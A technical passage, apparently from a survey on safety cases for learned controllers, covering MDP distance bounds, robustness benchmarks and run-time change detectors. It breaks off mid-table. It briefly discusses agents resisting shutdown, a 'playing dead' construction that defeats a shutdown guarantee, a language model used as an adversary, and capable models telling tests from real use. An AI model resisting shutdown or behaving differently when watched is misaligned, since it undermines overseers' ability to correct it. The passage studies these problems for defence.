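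A controller that influences its own reward also involves several components at once. Suppose the vehicle earns a reward whenever a scanner at the dock registers a parcel, and learns in training that bumping the scanner also registers one. Neither the reward rule nor the transitions have changed. The vehicle uses the transitions to reach a state in which the rule rewards the wrong thing. If the developers describe the bumped scanner as a corrupted $R$, they leave out the policy's role in causing the corruption. If they include the scanner's condition in the state, the nominal MDP itself rewards bumping. Freezing the policy after training preserves the bumping, so the safety case needs evidence about what the policy learned as well as about changes in the warehouse.

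### One distance for the whole MDP

Developers could avoid the labels by measuring a single distance between the nominal MDP and the real one. Gunter and colleagues try this for one kind of safety, an AI agent not resisting shutdown. They represent shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave.

Their main distance compares a state $s_1$ of one MDP with a state $s_2$ of the other:

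$$d(s_1,s_2) = \max_a \Big\{ c_R\,\big|r_1(s_1,a) - r_2(s_2,a)\big| + c_T\,W_d\big(P_1(\cdot \mid s_1,a),\,P_2(\cdot \mid s_2,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

$W_d$ is the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move between states to turn one distribution into the other. Two states are thus close if they give similar rewards and lead to states that are close. The weights $c_R$ and $c_T$ add up to 1. The distance between the MDPs is the largest distance from any state in either MDP to the nearest state in the other.

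This avoids several problems with labels. If an ignored motor command and a spinning wheel produce the same $\bar P$ and the same rewards, the distance between them is zero. The two MDPs can have different states, so splitting a state into two similar ones barely changes the distance.

The theorem covers all nearly optimal policies. Suppose that in the nominal MDP, every policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reaches the safe states within $N$ steps on average. Then there is a distance $\delta$ such that in any MDP closer than $\delta$ to the nominal one, every policy whose return is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best reaches them within $N+1$ steps on average. The theorem also requires that no other state in the new MDP lie within $\sqrt{\delta}$ of the safe states.

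Gunter and colleagues show what goes wrong without this condition. In a construction they call "playing dead", they add a state that resembles shutdown but has a tiny probability of waking up, and redirect every route to shutdown into it. The new MDP can be as close to the old one as they like, but nearly optimal policies never reach the safe states. In the warehouse, this would be an off switch that only puts the vehicle on standby. If the chance of waking is 1 in 10,000 per step, the vehicle wakes within 200 steps in at most 2% of runs, but it will almost certainly wake eventually. A small distance between the MDPs can therefore support a claim about a short run without supporting one about permanent shutdown.

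The definition of safety is also weak, as Gunter and colleagues acknowledge. Adding a 1 in $N$ chance of shutdown to every step makes any agent reach the safe states within $N$ steps on average, whatever it does in the meantime. An agent may also resist shutdown for a while and do harm before it stops. Calculating the distance also takes a lot of computation. For two MDPs with 1,000 states and five actions each, the paper's worst-case formula gives more than $10^{16}$ operations.

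For a frozen policy, they use a different distance,

$$\tfrac12\,|S|\,b\,\lVert \delta S\rVert_1 + \lVert \delta T\rVert_1 .$$

Here $\lVert\delta S\rVert_1$ measures how far the states move in the policy's input space, $b$ limits how steeply the policy responds, and $\lVert\delta T\rVert_1$ adds up the changes in all the transition probabilities. So the single distance is a sum of an input term and a transition term, much like $\delta_O$ and $\delta_P$.

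They prove that for small enough changes, the probability of eventually reaching the safe states falls by less than this distance times

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\Big)|S_{\text{safe}}|,$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix among the states from which the agent can still reach safety. It reflects how slowly runs end. If $\lambda = 0.99$, a run lasts roughly 100 steps, and with one safe state the factor is 10,100. Take 1,000 states and five actions, and let the transition probabilities for each pair change by 0.00001 in total. The distance is 0.05, and the product is 505, which is no limit on a probability. Counting the same change along a nominal run of 100 steps on average gives at most $100 \times 0.000005 = 0.0005$. The formula of Gunter and colleagues is so much looser because it adds up changes at all states, whether or not the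 agent visits them, although it also allows the states to move. They concede that their bounds may permit only changes too small to be useful.

Their intended applications include language models, where the state is the model's internal representation of a text. They expect the guarantee to weaken as models become more capable, because a more capable model is better at telling a test from real use, so its representations of the two lie further apart. Developers can at least detect this by measuring the representations.

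A whole-MDP distance covers interactions in principle, because it compares the nominal MDP with one in which everything has changed at once. But to use it, developers need a limit on how far the real warehouse can be from the nominal one. They usually have separate limits from inspecting the camera, the brakes and the floor, and to combine those they must add them again. The distance can also greatly overstate the danger of a single fault. In the braking example, the worn brakes change the next state after every braking command, which makes $\lVert\delta T\rVert_1$ very large, even though the vehicle with only that fault stops in time.

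## Experiments that change one component or several

In a simulator, an experimenter can introduce one threat, hold everything else fixed and count the failures. Simulated experiments are therefore the obvious way to estimate the terms of the interaction formula, which requires failure probabilities with neither threat, with each threat alone and with both. The experiments below rarely cover all four conditions. Several change one component per run, others change several together without testing them separately, and nearly all report returns, errors or success rates instead of failure probabilities.

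### Noise in one place at a time

Gu and colleagues used their Robust Gymnasium benchmark to test policies trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method that improves a policy in small, cautious steps. The task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for running forward. In one set of tests, they trained the policy without noise, then added random noise with mean zero to its observations or its actions. In another, they added noise to the rewards during training and evaluated the resulting policies without it. Wibowo and colleagues list the returns:

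| Noise added to | When | Standard deviation | Return | Compared with no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 5751 | – |
| Observations | Evaluation | 0.10 | 901 | 84% lower |
| Observations | Evaluation | 0.15 | 616 | 89% lower |
| Actions | Evaluation | 0.10 | 3790 | 34% lower |
| Actions | Evaluation | 0.15 | 3072 | 47% lower |
| Rewards | Training | 0.10 | 6812 | 18% higher |
| Rewards | Training | 0.15 | 6351 | 10% higher |

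Equal standard deviations don't make sensor and motor faults equally severe, so this comparison doesn't show that sensor faults are more than twice as harmful. HalfCheetah's commands run from −1 to 1, so a standard deviation of 0.10 is 5% of their range. Its observations include both angles and speeds, and 0.10 may be a large error in one observation and a negligible error in another. Sensor noise also enters in more places, because there are 17 observations and six commands. The policy can then amplify that noise. If a command changes by 0.3 when a reading changes by 0.1, the error has tripled before it reaches a motor.

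It is also hard to tell from two noise levels how the damage grows. Observation noise of 0.10 already removes most of the return, so raising it to 0.15 can remove little more. The same increase in action noise raises the loss by 12 percentage points. For a safety case, it would be better to compare faults that are equally rare, such as the worst camera error and the worst motor error expected in 1,000 runs. That requires service records from a real machine.

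The reward test compares policies trained on different rewards, so it measures how noisy feedback affects training, not how a frozen policy responds to changed rewards. The higher returns are weak evidence that noisy rewards help, because Gu and colleagues used three random seeds for their single-agent experiments and returns can differ considerably between separately trained policies.

None of these figures is a failure probability. A return of 901 could come from a robot that runs slowly or from one that lies on its back and kicks.

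Tests with random noise can also underestimate the damage that a well-chosen error of the same size would do. On Ant, a four-legged simulated robot, Gu and colleagues used a large language model as the adversary. It received the current state and reward and returned a false state for the policy to act on, with the size of the alteration limited to between 0.2 and 0.8. These attacks reduced PPO's return more than uniform random noise from the same range did, and attacks every 100 steps did more harm than attacks every 500. A language model is unlikely to be the best possible attacker, so a stronger one would probably do more damage.

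### Rankings that depend on the change

Developers often use benchmarks to choose a training method, and the choice can depend on which component the benchmark changes. RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, trains controllers that act on images in one visual setting and evaluates them in others without further learning. Wibowo and colleagues sorted its published results by component. For a group of tasks with a simulated robot hand, they assign new colours to the starting distribution, a moving background and moving lights to the transitions, and a moved camera to the observation mechanism. The success rates of three training methods were, in percent:

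| Method | Training scene | New colours (hard) | Moving background (hard) | Moved camera (easy) | Moved camera (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 60 | 56 | 71 | 16 |
| SGQN | 89 | 32 | 32 | 73 | 51 |
| SRM | 67 | 37 | 34 | 61 | 13 |

PIE-G loses about 17% of its training performance with the easy camera change and 81% with the hard one. A developer who tested only colours and backgrounds would choose PIE-G, even though SGQN performs better with the hard camera change. Testing the easy camera change would not reveal this either, because the two methods perform almost equally there.

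The percentage losses are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues had no matched evaluations on the training scene. They instead read the reference values off published learning curves with a digitising tool and averaged the last 10% of training. They make no claim of statistical significance. An error of a few points in the reference values would not affect the comparison between PIE-G and SGQN on the hard camera change, because the success rates on the altered scenes come directly from the benchmark.

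Results also vary between changes to the same component. In CARLA, a driving simulator, Wibowo and colleagues assign both new weather and new road layouts to the starting distribution, $\mu_0$. A method called SVEA had a return of about 90 in training, 98 in the easy weather setting and 3.3 on the new roads. Another method, SRM, had returns of about 92, 90 and 13 in the same settings. For both methods, a high return in new weather did not predict a high return on new roads. A safety case therefore has to name the actual change that was tested, not just the component it belongs to.

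Relative losses can also mislead, because a controller that performed poorly in training has less to lose. In the CARLA tests, the method DrQ never lost more than 58%, the smallest maximum loss of the seven methods, but its training return was only 38. In the hard weather, DrQ lost 40% and SRM lost 51%, yet SRM still scored 45 to DrQ's 23.

### Five changes in one grid world

The policies in these benchmarks could not learn from the altered conditions. Wibowo and colleagues ran an experiment on learners that keep training after a change, because they found no earlier study that changed each of their five components separately in one environment during learning.

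The environment is a grid of 30 by 30 cells with ten obstacles and one goal. The agent can move one cell in four directions or stay put, and it sees only a small square around itself. The experimenters trained it with PPO and two other methods: DQN, which estimates the value of each action from stored experience, and A2C, which adjusts a policy using fresh experience. Training lasted 400 episodes. After episode 250 they made one of five changes, or none, and let the learning continue:

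- **Starting distribution:** the agent starts on the right side of the grid instead of the bottom.
- **Transitions:** the obstacles, which used to stand still, move one cell at every step.
- **Observation mechanism:** the agent's view shifts by one cell along both axes, and whatever leaves one edge reappears at the opposite edge.
- **Policy implementation:** the program rounds the network's outputs to multiples of a fixed step before it selects an action.
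- **Rewards:** a move costs 0.1 instead of 0.0001, hitting an obstacle costs 1 instead of 10, and reaching the goal earns 1 instead of 10.

The new rewards reduce the penalty for an obstacle from 100,000 times the penalty for a move to ten times, so an agent that is still learning has much less incentive to avoid obstacles.

To compare the responses, Wibowo and colleagues define a shift adaptation score between 0 and 1. Let $Z_{\text{pre}}$ be the average success rate in the 50 episodes before the change and $Z_{\text{post}}$ the average in the 150 episodes after it. They first combine the two:

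$$Z_{\text{final}} = Z_{\text{post}} + \frac{1-Z_{\text{post}}}{2-Z_{\text{post}}}\,\big(Z_{\text{pre}} - Z_{\text{post}}\big).$$

Let $Z_{\min}$ be the lowest success rate after the change and $Z_{\text{end}}$ the rate at the end. $T$ is the number of episodes from the change until the success rate, after its low point, reaches 90%. It is 150 if that never happens and 0 if no recovery was necessary. The score is

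$$\text{SAS} = \frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\,Z_{\text{end}}}}{1 + \dfrac{T}{150}\,\big(1-(Z_{\text{end}}-Z_{\min})\big)\,(1-Z_{\text{end}})}.$$

The numerator rewards a high success rate, and the denominator penalises slow recovery. Averaged over five runs, the scores were:

| Changed component | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting distribution | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Transitions | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
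| Observation mechanism | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Policy implementation | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Rewards | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

Moving obstacles are the easiest change for DQN and the hardest for the other two methods. Averaged over all components, the three methods score 0.65, 0.62 and 0.60, so a single overall score would make them look nearly the same. Wibowo and colleagues caution that several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The 0.45 gap between DQN and PPO on moving obstacles is more convincing than their 0.02 gap on rounding.

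Comparing each learner with its own earlier performance understates the damage, because the learners were still improving when the change began. The averages over all 400 episodes imply that, when nothing changed, DQN succeeded in about 99% of the last 150 episodes, up from 96% just before episode 250. Rounding the outputs therefore lowered its success rate by about 13 percentage points, not the 9 that a before-and-after comparison gives. PPO's success rate rose from 73% to 81% after the rounding began, but it stayed below that of the PPO runs with no change.

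The score measures adaptation and would be a bad measure of safety. Good performance before the change raises it. With the shifted view, DQN succeeded in 44% of the remaining episodes, but this enters the formula as 0.64 because DQN had done so well before. A deep drop can also raise the score, even though in a warehouse the episodes at the bottom of the drop are the ones in which people get hurt. If two learners both have $Z_{\text{final}} = Z_{\text{end}} = 0.8$ and never get back to 90%, one that sank to 0.7 scores 0.68, while one that sank to 0.1 scores 0.75 because it recovered more.

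For a frozen policy, the relevant evidence is performance before any learning from the new conditions. The study reports this separately as the immediate impact, which is the success rate just after the change minus the rate just before it. Each rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so one new episode can shift it by at most 0.02. With the new starting positions, DQN's immediate impact averaged −0.020 over five runs, so the first episode failed in all five. With the shifted view, it averaged −0.016, so the first episode failed in at least four of the five. These results are alarming, but each comes from only five episodes, and the rest of the data describes controllers that were still learning.

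### The same fault with different timing

An older experiment varied how disturbances change over time, which the component labels do not describe. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) trained controllers to balance a pole on a moving cart. They then disturbed, one at a time, the observations, the force that drives the cart, and the dynamics, using a push at the top of the pole for the dynamics. Each disturbance took the form of random noise, a lasting step, a brief impulse, a sawtooth wave or a triangle wave. Each result is an average over 25 episodes of at most 250 control steps.

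The pattern of a disturbance mattered as much as where it was applied. An error in the observations that lasted two steps had little effect on any controller, even when it was very large, but a sawtooth wave in the same observations quickly reduced performance to nearly zero. Random noise in the observations did fairly little harm, unlike in the HalfCheetah results, though the tasks and noise scales differ. Calling a controller "robust to observation faults" would therefore be accurate for a camera that drops a frame or two, but not for one whose reading drifts and resets.

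Overall, Glossop and colleagues found that the controllers tolerated disturbed actions better than disturbed observations or dynamics. PPO was almost perfectly robust to a lasting step of up to 5 newtons in the driving force. This comparison has the same weakness as the one at equal noise levels on HalfCheetah, because the observation errors are in metres, radians and their rates of change, while the actions and pushes are in newtons. Even two 5-newton forces differ in severity if one acts on the cart and the other on the top of the pole.

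Their main performance measure also gives limited information about falls, which a safety case would need to count. It assigns each step a value that is highest when the cart and pole are where they should be, then averages over the steps that the run lasted. If an episode ends after 50 of its 250 steps, the total is divided by 50, so the missing 200 steps do not lower the score.

The study included two methods designed for robustness, RARL and RAP, which both train the controller against adversaries. RARL used a single adversary that pushed the pole, and RAP used a population of adversaries that disturbed the controller's actions. Neither method was consistently better than ordinary PPO, though each had some advantage against the kind of disturbance it had trained on. Glossop and colleagues suggest that training against a mixture of disturbances might generalise more widely.

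Robustness did carry over between components in one case. In domain randomisation, developers change $P$ by varying the simulator's physical parameters during training, here the length and mass of the pole and the mass of the cart. With the widest range of variation, PPO's error on the cart-pole under noisy observations and actions fell from 2.53 to 0.35, although the training had varied only the physical parameters. Its error under pushes fell from 20.6 to 1.5, while its error in the normal setting rose slightly, from 0.18 to 0.28. The benefit did not clearly extend to a harder task, in which a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circular path, so developers have to test whether training on one component protects against changes in another.

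Adding noise during training was less successful. Controllers trained with random noise in their observations earned almost no return, and for the other two places, controllers trained without noise usually did best. Training PPO with disturbed dynamics for up to twice the usual number of steps did not remove the disadvantage.

### Several changes at once

The supplement to the same study comes closest to measuring an interaction. Glossop and colleagues varied two properties together over a grid of values and mapped each controller's error. Such a grid is a factorial design that includes the normal setting, each change alone and both changes together, which are all the cases required by the interaction formula.

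The cart-pole experiments varied the pole's length and mass. For most controllers, scaling both up or both down gave a lower error than scaling just one. The interaction in the formula is then negative, unless one of the changes alone lowers the error below its level in the normal setting. A developer who added the separate increases would overestimate the error from making both changes. Length and mass both belong to the transitions, so interactions can occur within a single component.

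The quadrotor map varies two components together, the mass of the drone ($P$) and noise on its actions ($X$). A lighter drone was harder to control at every noise level. Unexpectedly, the controllers did better with more noise, most visibly when the WCPG controller flew a light drone. Glossop and colleagues don't calculate the size of any interaction or explain why the noise helped. The maps show tracking error, so a negative interaction in them need not mean a negative interaction in the probability of a crash.

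Another of their results is a reason not to test only the most extreme setting. Ordinary PPO had an error of 17.3 when the cart-pole's parameters were 1.5 times their normal values, but only 6.9 when they were eight times normal. A developer who tested only the extreme setting would have underestimated the error at the milder one by 60%. The controller may have failed differently at the extreme, for instance by dropping the pole sooner, but an average error is not enough to tell whether it did.

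The same set of tests applied observation noise and action noise together, which gave the error of 2.53 for ordinary PPO. The error varied widely, with a reported spread of 5.96. The comparison doesn't include either kind of noise alone at the same level, so it doesn't show how much each contributed, or whether one was harmless.

Some of the RL-ViGen tests have the same limitation in a less obvious form. For a group of robot-arm tasks, the easy setting changes the background, the medium setting also adds moving light and a recoloured arm, and the hard setting also adds a moving video behind the arm. PIE-G lost about 30%, 60% and 67% respectively. Wibowo and colleagues conclude that settings that change both the starting distribution and the transitions are harder for the better methods than the one that changes only the starting distribution. This describes the results correctly, but nobody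 tested moving light with the original background, so the extra 30 points could come from moving light alone or only from its combination with the new background. The medium setting also recolours the arm, which is another change to $\mu_0$ and makes the cause even harder to identify.

Although Robust Gymnasium can combine disturbances from different parts of the loop, the combined runs that Gu and colleagues describe stay inside the environment. In one, gravity and wind vary while Ant is learning, according to

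$$\text{gravity} = 14.715 + 4.905\,\sin(0.5\,i), \qquad \text{wind} = 1.0 + 0.2\,\sin(0.5\,i),$$

where $i$ is the episode number. The learning method, OMPO, did much worse than under constant conditions. Since both formulas contain the same sine, gravity and wind always rise and fall together. The learner never meets strong gravity with weak wind, and no analysis of these runs could separate the two effects. In a related test, the distance to a door and the height of its handle vary together by design, because the purpose is to see whether a controller relies on the correlation.

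When changes share a cause, as a dusty lens and worn brakes might, a test that always worsens them together may match the real fleet better than a test of each alone. But the result applies only while the changes remain linked. If someone cleans the lens but doesn't repair the brakes, the vehicle is in a condition that the test didn't include.

Gu and colleagues describe work on more than one kind of disturbance at a time as rare, and cite a 2017 study of robust policy learning by Mandlekar and colleagues as an exception. A larger test appeared in 2026. Goh, Yang and Luan (2026), in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, compared a slow planner, which evaluates hundreds of possible action sequences at every step, with a small network trained to imitate it. They applied five disturbances simultaneously on 102 simulated tasks:

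- noise in each observation, with a standard deviation of 0.5% of that quantity's own spread;
- noise in the actions, with a standard deviation of 0.005;
- one or two sudden kicks to the velocity per episode;
- a change in gravity of up to about 5% that lasts the whole episode;
- an extra force that acts in a random 15% of steps.

Scaling the observation noise to the spread of each quantity avoids part of the problem with HalfCheetah's observations, where a value of 0.10 meant something different for angles than for speeds. The disturbances also range from constant to momentary.

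The combined effect was large in some groups of tasks and absent in others. On 39 mostly locomotion tasks, the planner's average return fell from 820 to 616. On 50 robot-arm tasks, its success rate fell from 84% to 51%. On ten tasks with a simulated hand driven by muscles, the success rate stayed at 40%. In a fourth group, it was 65% without disturbances and 66% with them, but the second figure leaves out one of the group's four tasks, which crashed the simulator when the experimenters added physical disturbances.

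Goh and colleagues infer that the network is more sensitive to the disturbances than the planner, because the network's return on the locomotion tasks fell by 35% and the planner's by 25%. The absolute losses are much closer, at 218 for the network and 204 for the planner. The network's relative loss is larger mainly because it started from a lower return, 623. On the robot-arm tasks the difference is somewhat clearer, with a drop of 40 percentage points for the network and 33 for the planner.

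This design does not measure interactions between disturbances. A 25% loss could equally come from five disturbances that each cause a 5% loss, from a force that causes all of it, or from disturbances that are harmless alone but harmful in pairs. The kicks and the extra force seem the most likely causes, because the action noise is 20 times smaller than the weaker level in the HalfCheetah test. However, the combined score cannot confirm that, so an engineer would not know which disturbance to address first.

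For a safety case, a combined score still has one advantage over a collection of single tests, because the top claim is about the whole system and the combined test measures how the whole system performs with several things wrong at once. If the five disturbances occurred together at these strengths, the result would apply directly, and nobody would need to know how they interact. The developer would need to know that to apply the result to a different mixture, such as a site with the same kicks but no change in gravity.

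### The runs an interaction test needs

Measuring all the pairwise interactions among five disturbances takes 16 conditions: one with no disturbance, five with one and ten with two. Testing every combination takes 32. If each disturbance can be absent, mild or severe, the number rises to $3^5 = 243$, even with the timing fixed.

The number of runs per condition is the greater obstacle. Suppose the failure probability is about 2% in each of the four conditions that the interaction formula compares, with $n$ independent runs in each. The standard error of the estimated interaction is then

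$$\sqrt{\frac{4 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}{n}} .$$

With 25 runs per condition, as in the cart-pole averages, the 95% margin of error is roughly 11 percentage points, which would hide an interaction several times larger than the failure probability. Reducing the margin to one percentage point takes about 3,000 runs per condition, or 48,000 runs for all 16. That many runs is feasible in a fast simulator but not with a real vehicle on a warehouse floor. A developer could use the real vehicle to test only the few combinations that look dangerous in simulation, though this works only if the simulator represents those combinations correctly.

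A safety case is about the specific controller that will be deployed, which these benchmarks don't evaluate. Gu and colleagues average over three to five random seeds, and Goh and colleagues use three per task. Each seed produces a different trained controller, so the averages describe the training method. The warehouse will run a single frozen policy, which may be better or worse than the average. The fact that PPO usually copes with weak motors is a reason to try it, but not evidence that this network will stop in time. The developer has to repeat the tests on the network that will be deployed.

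An experiment supports claims only about the conditions it tests. Suppose a developer runs the frozen policy 3,000 times in each of four conditions: a clean vehicle, a lens with up to a stated amount of dust, brakes with as little as half their force, and both faults together. If the runs sample the permitted severities in the proportions expected in use, they support a bound on the failure probability in each condition, for faults that stay constant within a run. They don't cover a lens that is splashed halfway round a bend, or a slow processor combined with the other two faults.

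## Experiments on detecting a change and finding its source

No test programme covers every fault, every moment at which a fault can begin and every combination of faults. A safety case can therefore also rely on a run-time monitor, which compares the data from each run with data from training. While the two look alike, the learned controller drives, and the earlier tests count as evidence about it. When they differ, the monitor raises an alarm and a fallback policy takes over. With such a monitor,

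$$p_{\text{fail}} = \Pr(\text{failure before any alarm}) + \Pr(\text{failure after the fallback takes over}).$$

The first term depends mainly on the detector. The second also depends on how much time the alarm leaves and what the fallback can do in that time.

A monitor may have to detect a change, assess whether it is dangerous, or identify which component changed. Success at one of these tasks implies little about the others. A repainted wall changes the camera image, so an alarm correctly detects a change even if the vehicle drives as safely as before. A film of oil on the road may hardly alter the image and still cause a collision. Finding the source matters because it can determine the right response, since driving slowly to a parking bay is sensible with weak brakes but not with a broken camera.

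### What counts as an unknown situation

Even noticing a change requires a definition of what is normal, and a controller has no list of known classes to check its inputs against. In their 2024 robot-arm study, Haider and colleagues give three reasons why a situation may be unknown. The environment may have changed after training, which is the case their experiments concern; training may never have explored that part of an unchanged environment; or the policy may have failed to learn from what it encountered.

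The strictest definition treats every state, transition or episode that did not occur in training as unknown. This supports strong claims about behaviour, but a warehouse vehicle would have to stop whenever a pallet stood a centimetre from its old place. Haider and colleagues therefore list seven ways to measure similarity instead:

- Single states: a state is familiar if it lies close to a training state.
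- Trajectories: the distances add up over a whole sequence. A route with the same shape as the training route, but two metres to one side, can then count as less familiar than a zigzag close to it.
- The process: a model of the training MDP predicts what happens next, and a large error means that the process has changed.
- Context: the process is basically the same, but a property such as friction has a new value.
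- Meaning: what matters is the kind of object, not the pixels. A worker in a new coat is still a worker. They know of no universal way to measure this.
- Value: two situations are similar if the expected future reward is similar. The reward is usually unavailable after deployment.
- The task: picking up boxes and throwing them produce very different states, though the environment is the same.

The value definition comes closest to measuring danger, if the reward reflects harm, but it is one of the hardest to use at run time. The detectors in the study use the first three definitions.

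### A robot arm and five altered environments

In a simulator, an arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper has to pick up a box from a table and carry it to a target. The policy receives 25 numbers about the positions and movements of the gripper and the box. Haider and colleagues trained it for three million steps, froze it and recorded 100 normal episodes to fit the detectors. They then ran it for 100 episodes in each of five altered environments. They counted an episode as critical if the box fell to the floor or from a height of more than 10 cm.

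For every critical episode, they also worked out how early an intervention had to come. They recreated the episode and, one step before the drop, switched to a fallback policy that holds the arm still. If the box still fell, they tried switching two steps before, and so on.

| Environment | Target reached | Critical episodes | Preventable by holding still | Average warning needed (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
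| Normal | 99 | 0 | – | – |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 | 12.6 |
| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 30 | 30 | 18.9 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 16.3 |
| Box starts near the table's edges | 89 | 12 | 11 | 9.9 |
| Box moves by itself at 0.25 m/s | 44 | 68 | 27 | 20.2 |

The unusual starting position changes $\mu_0$. The other four change $P$, because the observations don't include the box's size, weight or shape, or whatever is pushing it. None of the five changes involves a faulty sensor or motor. With the heavy box, 82 of the 100 episodes succeeded and 30 were critical, so at least 12 included a dangerous drop and still ended at the target.

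The state detector measures the distance from the current state to the nearest training states. The sequence detector uses a network with memory to predict the next few states from earlier ones. The dynamics detector, PEDM, comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023). It uses five networks, each of which predicts a distribution over the next state from the current state and command. It then draws 200 samples from each distribution and compares all 1,000 with the actual next state.

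The 2023 paper defines OOD as a severe perturbation of the MDP that changes its transitions, and distinguishes this from ordinary sensor noise. It says a detector should not raise an alarm for a change too small to affect the policy's performance. The definition therefore takes severity into account, but the detector's score is only a prediction error, and a large error does not necessarily mean danger.

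The 2024 study scored the detectors in two ways. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen step from an altered environment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal step. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, and nobody has to choose an alarm threshold. For the other evaluation, Haider and colleagues set the threshold so that 99% of normal validation steps raised no alarm. They then counted the critical episodes in which an alarm came early enough for the fallback to work (true positives) and the alarms in episodes without a critical event (false positives). Each cell gives the state, sequence and dynamics detectors in that order:

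| Environment | AUROC | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large box | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.94 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.98 / 0.98 |
| Heavy box | 0.76 / 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.10 / 0.13 / 0.43 | 0.40 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
| Sphere | 0.97 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.58 / 0.69 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.97 / 0.98 |
| Unusual position | 0.83 / 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.92 / 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.86 / 0.70 / 0.52 |
| Moving box | 0.95 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.18 / 0.32 / 0.29 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
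| Average | 0.90 / 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.55 / 0.65 | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.81 |

Judged by timely alarms, the detectors are less effective and less alike than their average AUROCs suggest. On the heavy box, the AUROCs differ by only 0.02, but the dynamics detector gave timely warning of 13 drops and the state detector of three.

The environment had changed in all the false-positive episodes, but the changes were not dangerous. The rates of 0.81 to 0.85 therefore mainly measure how poorly the alarm separates harmless changes from dangerous ones. They don't show how often it would interrupt normal work. A rough estimate from the 99% threshold is that about 39% of normal 50-step runs would contain at least one alarm, if alarms at different steps were independent. Neighbouring steps tend to have similar scores, so the real figure is probably lower.

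Some drops count as missed because the fallback could not have prevented them. The published true-positive rates match whole numbers of episodes out of all critical episodes, including those that no intervention could have saved. On the moving box, only 27 of 68 critical episodes were preventable, so the highest possible rate was 0.40. Holding still presumably does little when the box slides off the table by itself. The sequence detector's rate of 0.32 corresponds to 22 of the 27 preventable episodes, so a perfect detector would have helped in only five more. Across all five environments, the fallback could have prevented 151 of 198 critical episodes, and the dynamics detector gave timely warning in 122. Of the remaining 76, the fallback could not have prevented 47, and the detector gave no timely warning in the other 29.

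The evaluation calculated these opportunities by comparing alarm times with the time of the latest intervention that worked. It didn't let the detectors trigger the fallback in a live run, where an alarm much earlier than that intervention might lead to a different outcome.

### Matching the detector to the component

A heavy box on a table has the same position and speed as a light one. Its weight affects the observations only when the arm interacts with it, and even then each state on its own may look ordinary. The anomaly is in how the box responds to a command, and the dynamics detector compares that response with its prediction. The warning needed was also long, averaging 18.9 steps. This may explain why even the dynamics detector missed 17 of the 30 drops, since it was often too late to hold still by the time the weight became apparent.

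The unusual starting position is an anomaly in the state itself, so the state detector can flag it immediately. The dynamics detector may miss it because a box near the edge still responds to the gripper much as usual. The state detector gave timely warning in all 11 preventable episodes and the dynamics detector in nine. A difference of two episodes is weak evidence on its own, but the state detector also had the higher AUROC (0.83 versus 0.77).

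A developer who uses the MDP decomposition to list threats can thus also use it to choose monitors, with a dynamics model for changes to $P$ and a state monitor for changes to $\mu_0$. This pairing is only a starting point, because the large box also changes $P$, yet the state detector gave timely warning in 43 of the 52 critical episodes with that box, compared with 3 of 30 with the heavy box. Responding to an alarm from either detector would catch at least as many drops as using the better one alone, but it would also produce at least as many false alarms.

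### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses a coarser version of this division. A sensory shift changes the observations but not the environment's dynamics, as when a vehicle trained by day drives at night. A semantic shift changes the dynamics, as when tyres lose grip. For semantic shifts, the survey describes a safety wrapper that checks at run time whether observed behaviour is consistent with learned behaviour. Broken brakes and a slippery floor would both count as semantic shifts, so the two labels do not separate $X$ from $P$.

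*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tests a much simpler detector on both kinds of shift. For each quantity in the state, the detector computes only the average of the last ten readings and how similar the newest reading is to the others. A standard outlier method turns these two features into a score. The detector takes about two seconds to train, compared with four minutes for the dynamics detector.

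The tests used a cart-pole and two simulated arms, Reacher and Pusher. When correlated noise disturbed the cart-pole's observations, DEEDEE's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.96, and the dynamics detector's was between 0.51 and 0.62. Aljaafari and colleagues write that DEEDEE beat the dynamics detector in all 12 tests with observation noise, but in their table it scored lower with strong noise on Reacher, 0.82 against 0.87. With severe faults in Reacher's commands, the dynamics detector scored 0.95 to 0.99, and DEEDEE 0.65 to 0.72. But on one type of command fault on Pusher, the dynamics detector scored only 0.50, while DEEDEE reached 0.76 or more. So which detector works best can depend on the robot as well as on the component that changes.

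Aljaafari and colleagues suggest that two features are enough because many anomalies affect the data in similar ways. If they are right, this similarity makes a change easier to detect but its source harder to find, because a score based on what faults have in common can't distinguish them. They leave open whether DEEDEE can tell different patterns of noise apart.

Their evaluation compares steps before the change with later steps in the same episode. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) shows why this can mislead. Some scores rise during an episode even when nothing is wrong, and the rise looks like a detection if the later steps are labelled "changed". The paper instead compares each score with one from a clean run at the same time step. On a simulated moon lander, this comparison lowered one detector's average AUROC from about 0.90 to 0.54. The 2024 arm study compared all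 steps of normal and altered episodes, so this problem should affect it much less.

OOD-RL-Bench tested eight detectors on nine changes, with 20 episodes for each change and a single trained policy. Sorted by component, the best result for each change was:

| Change | Component | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
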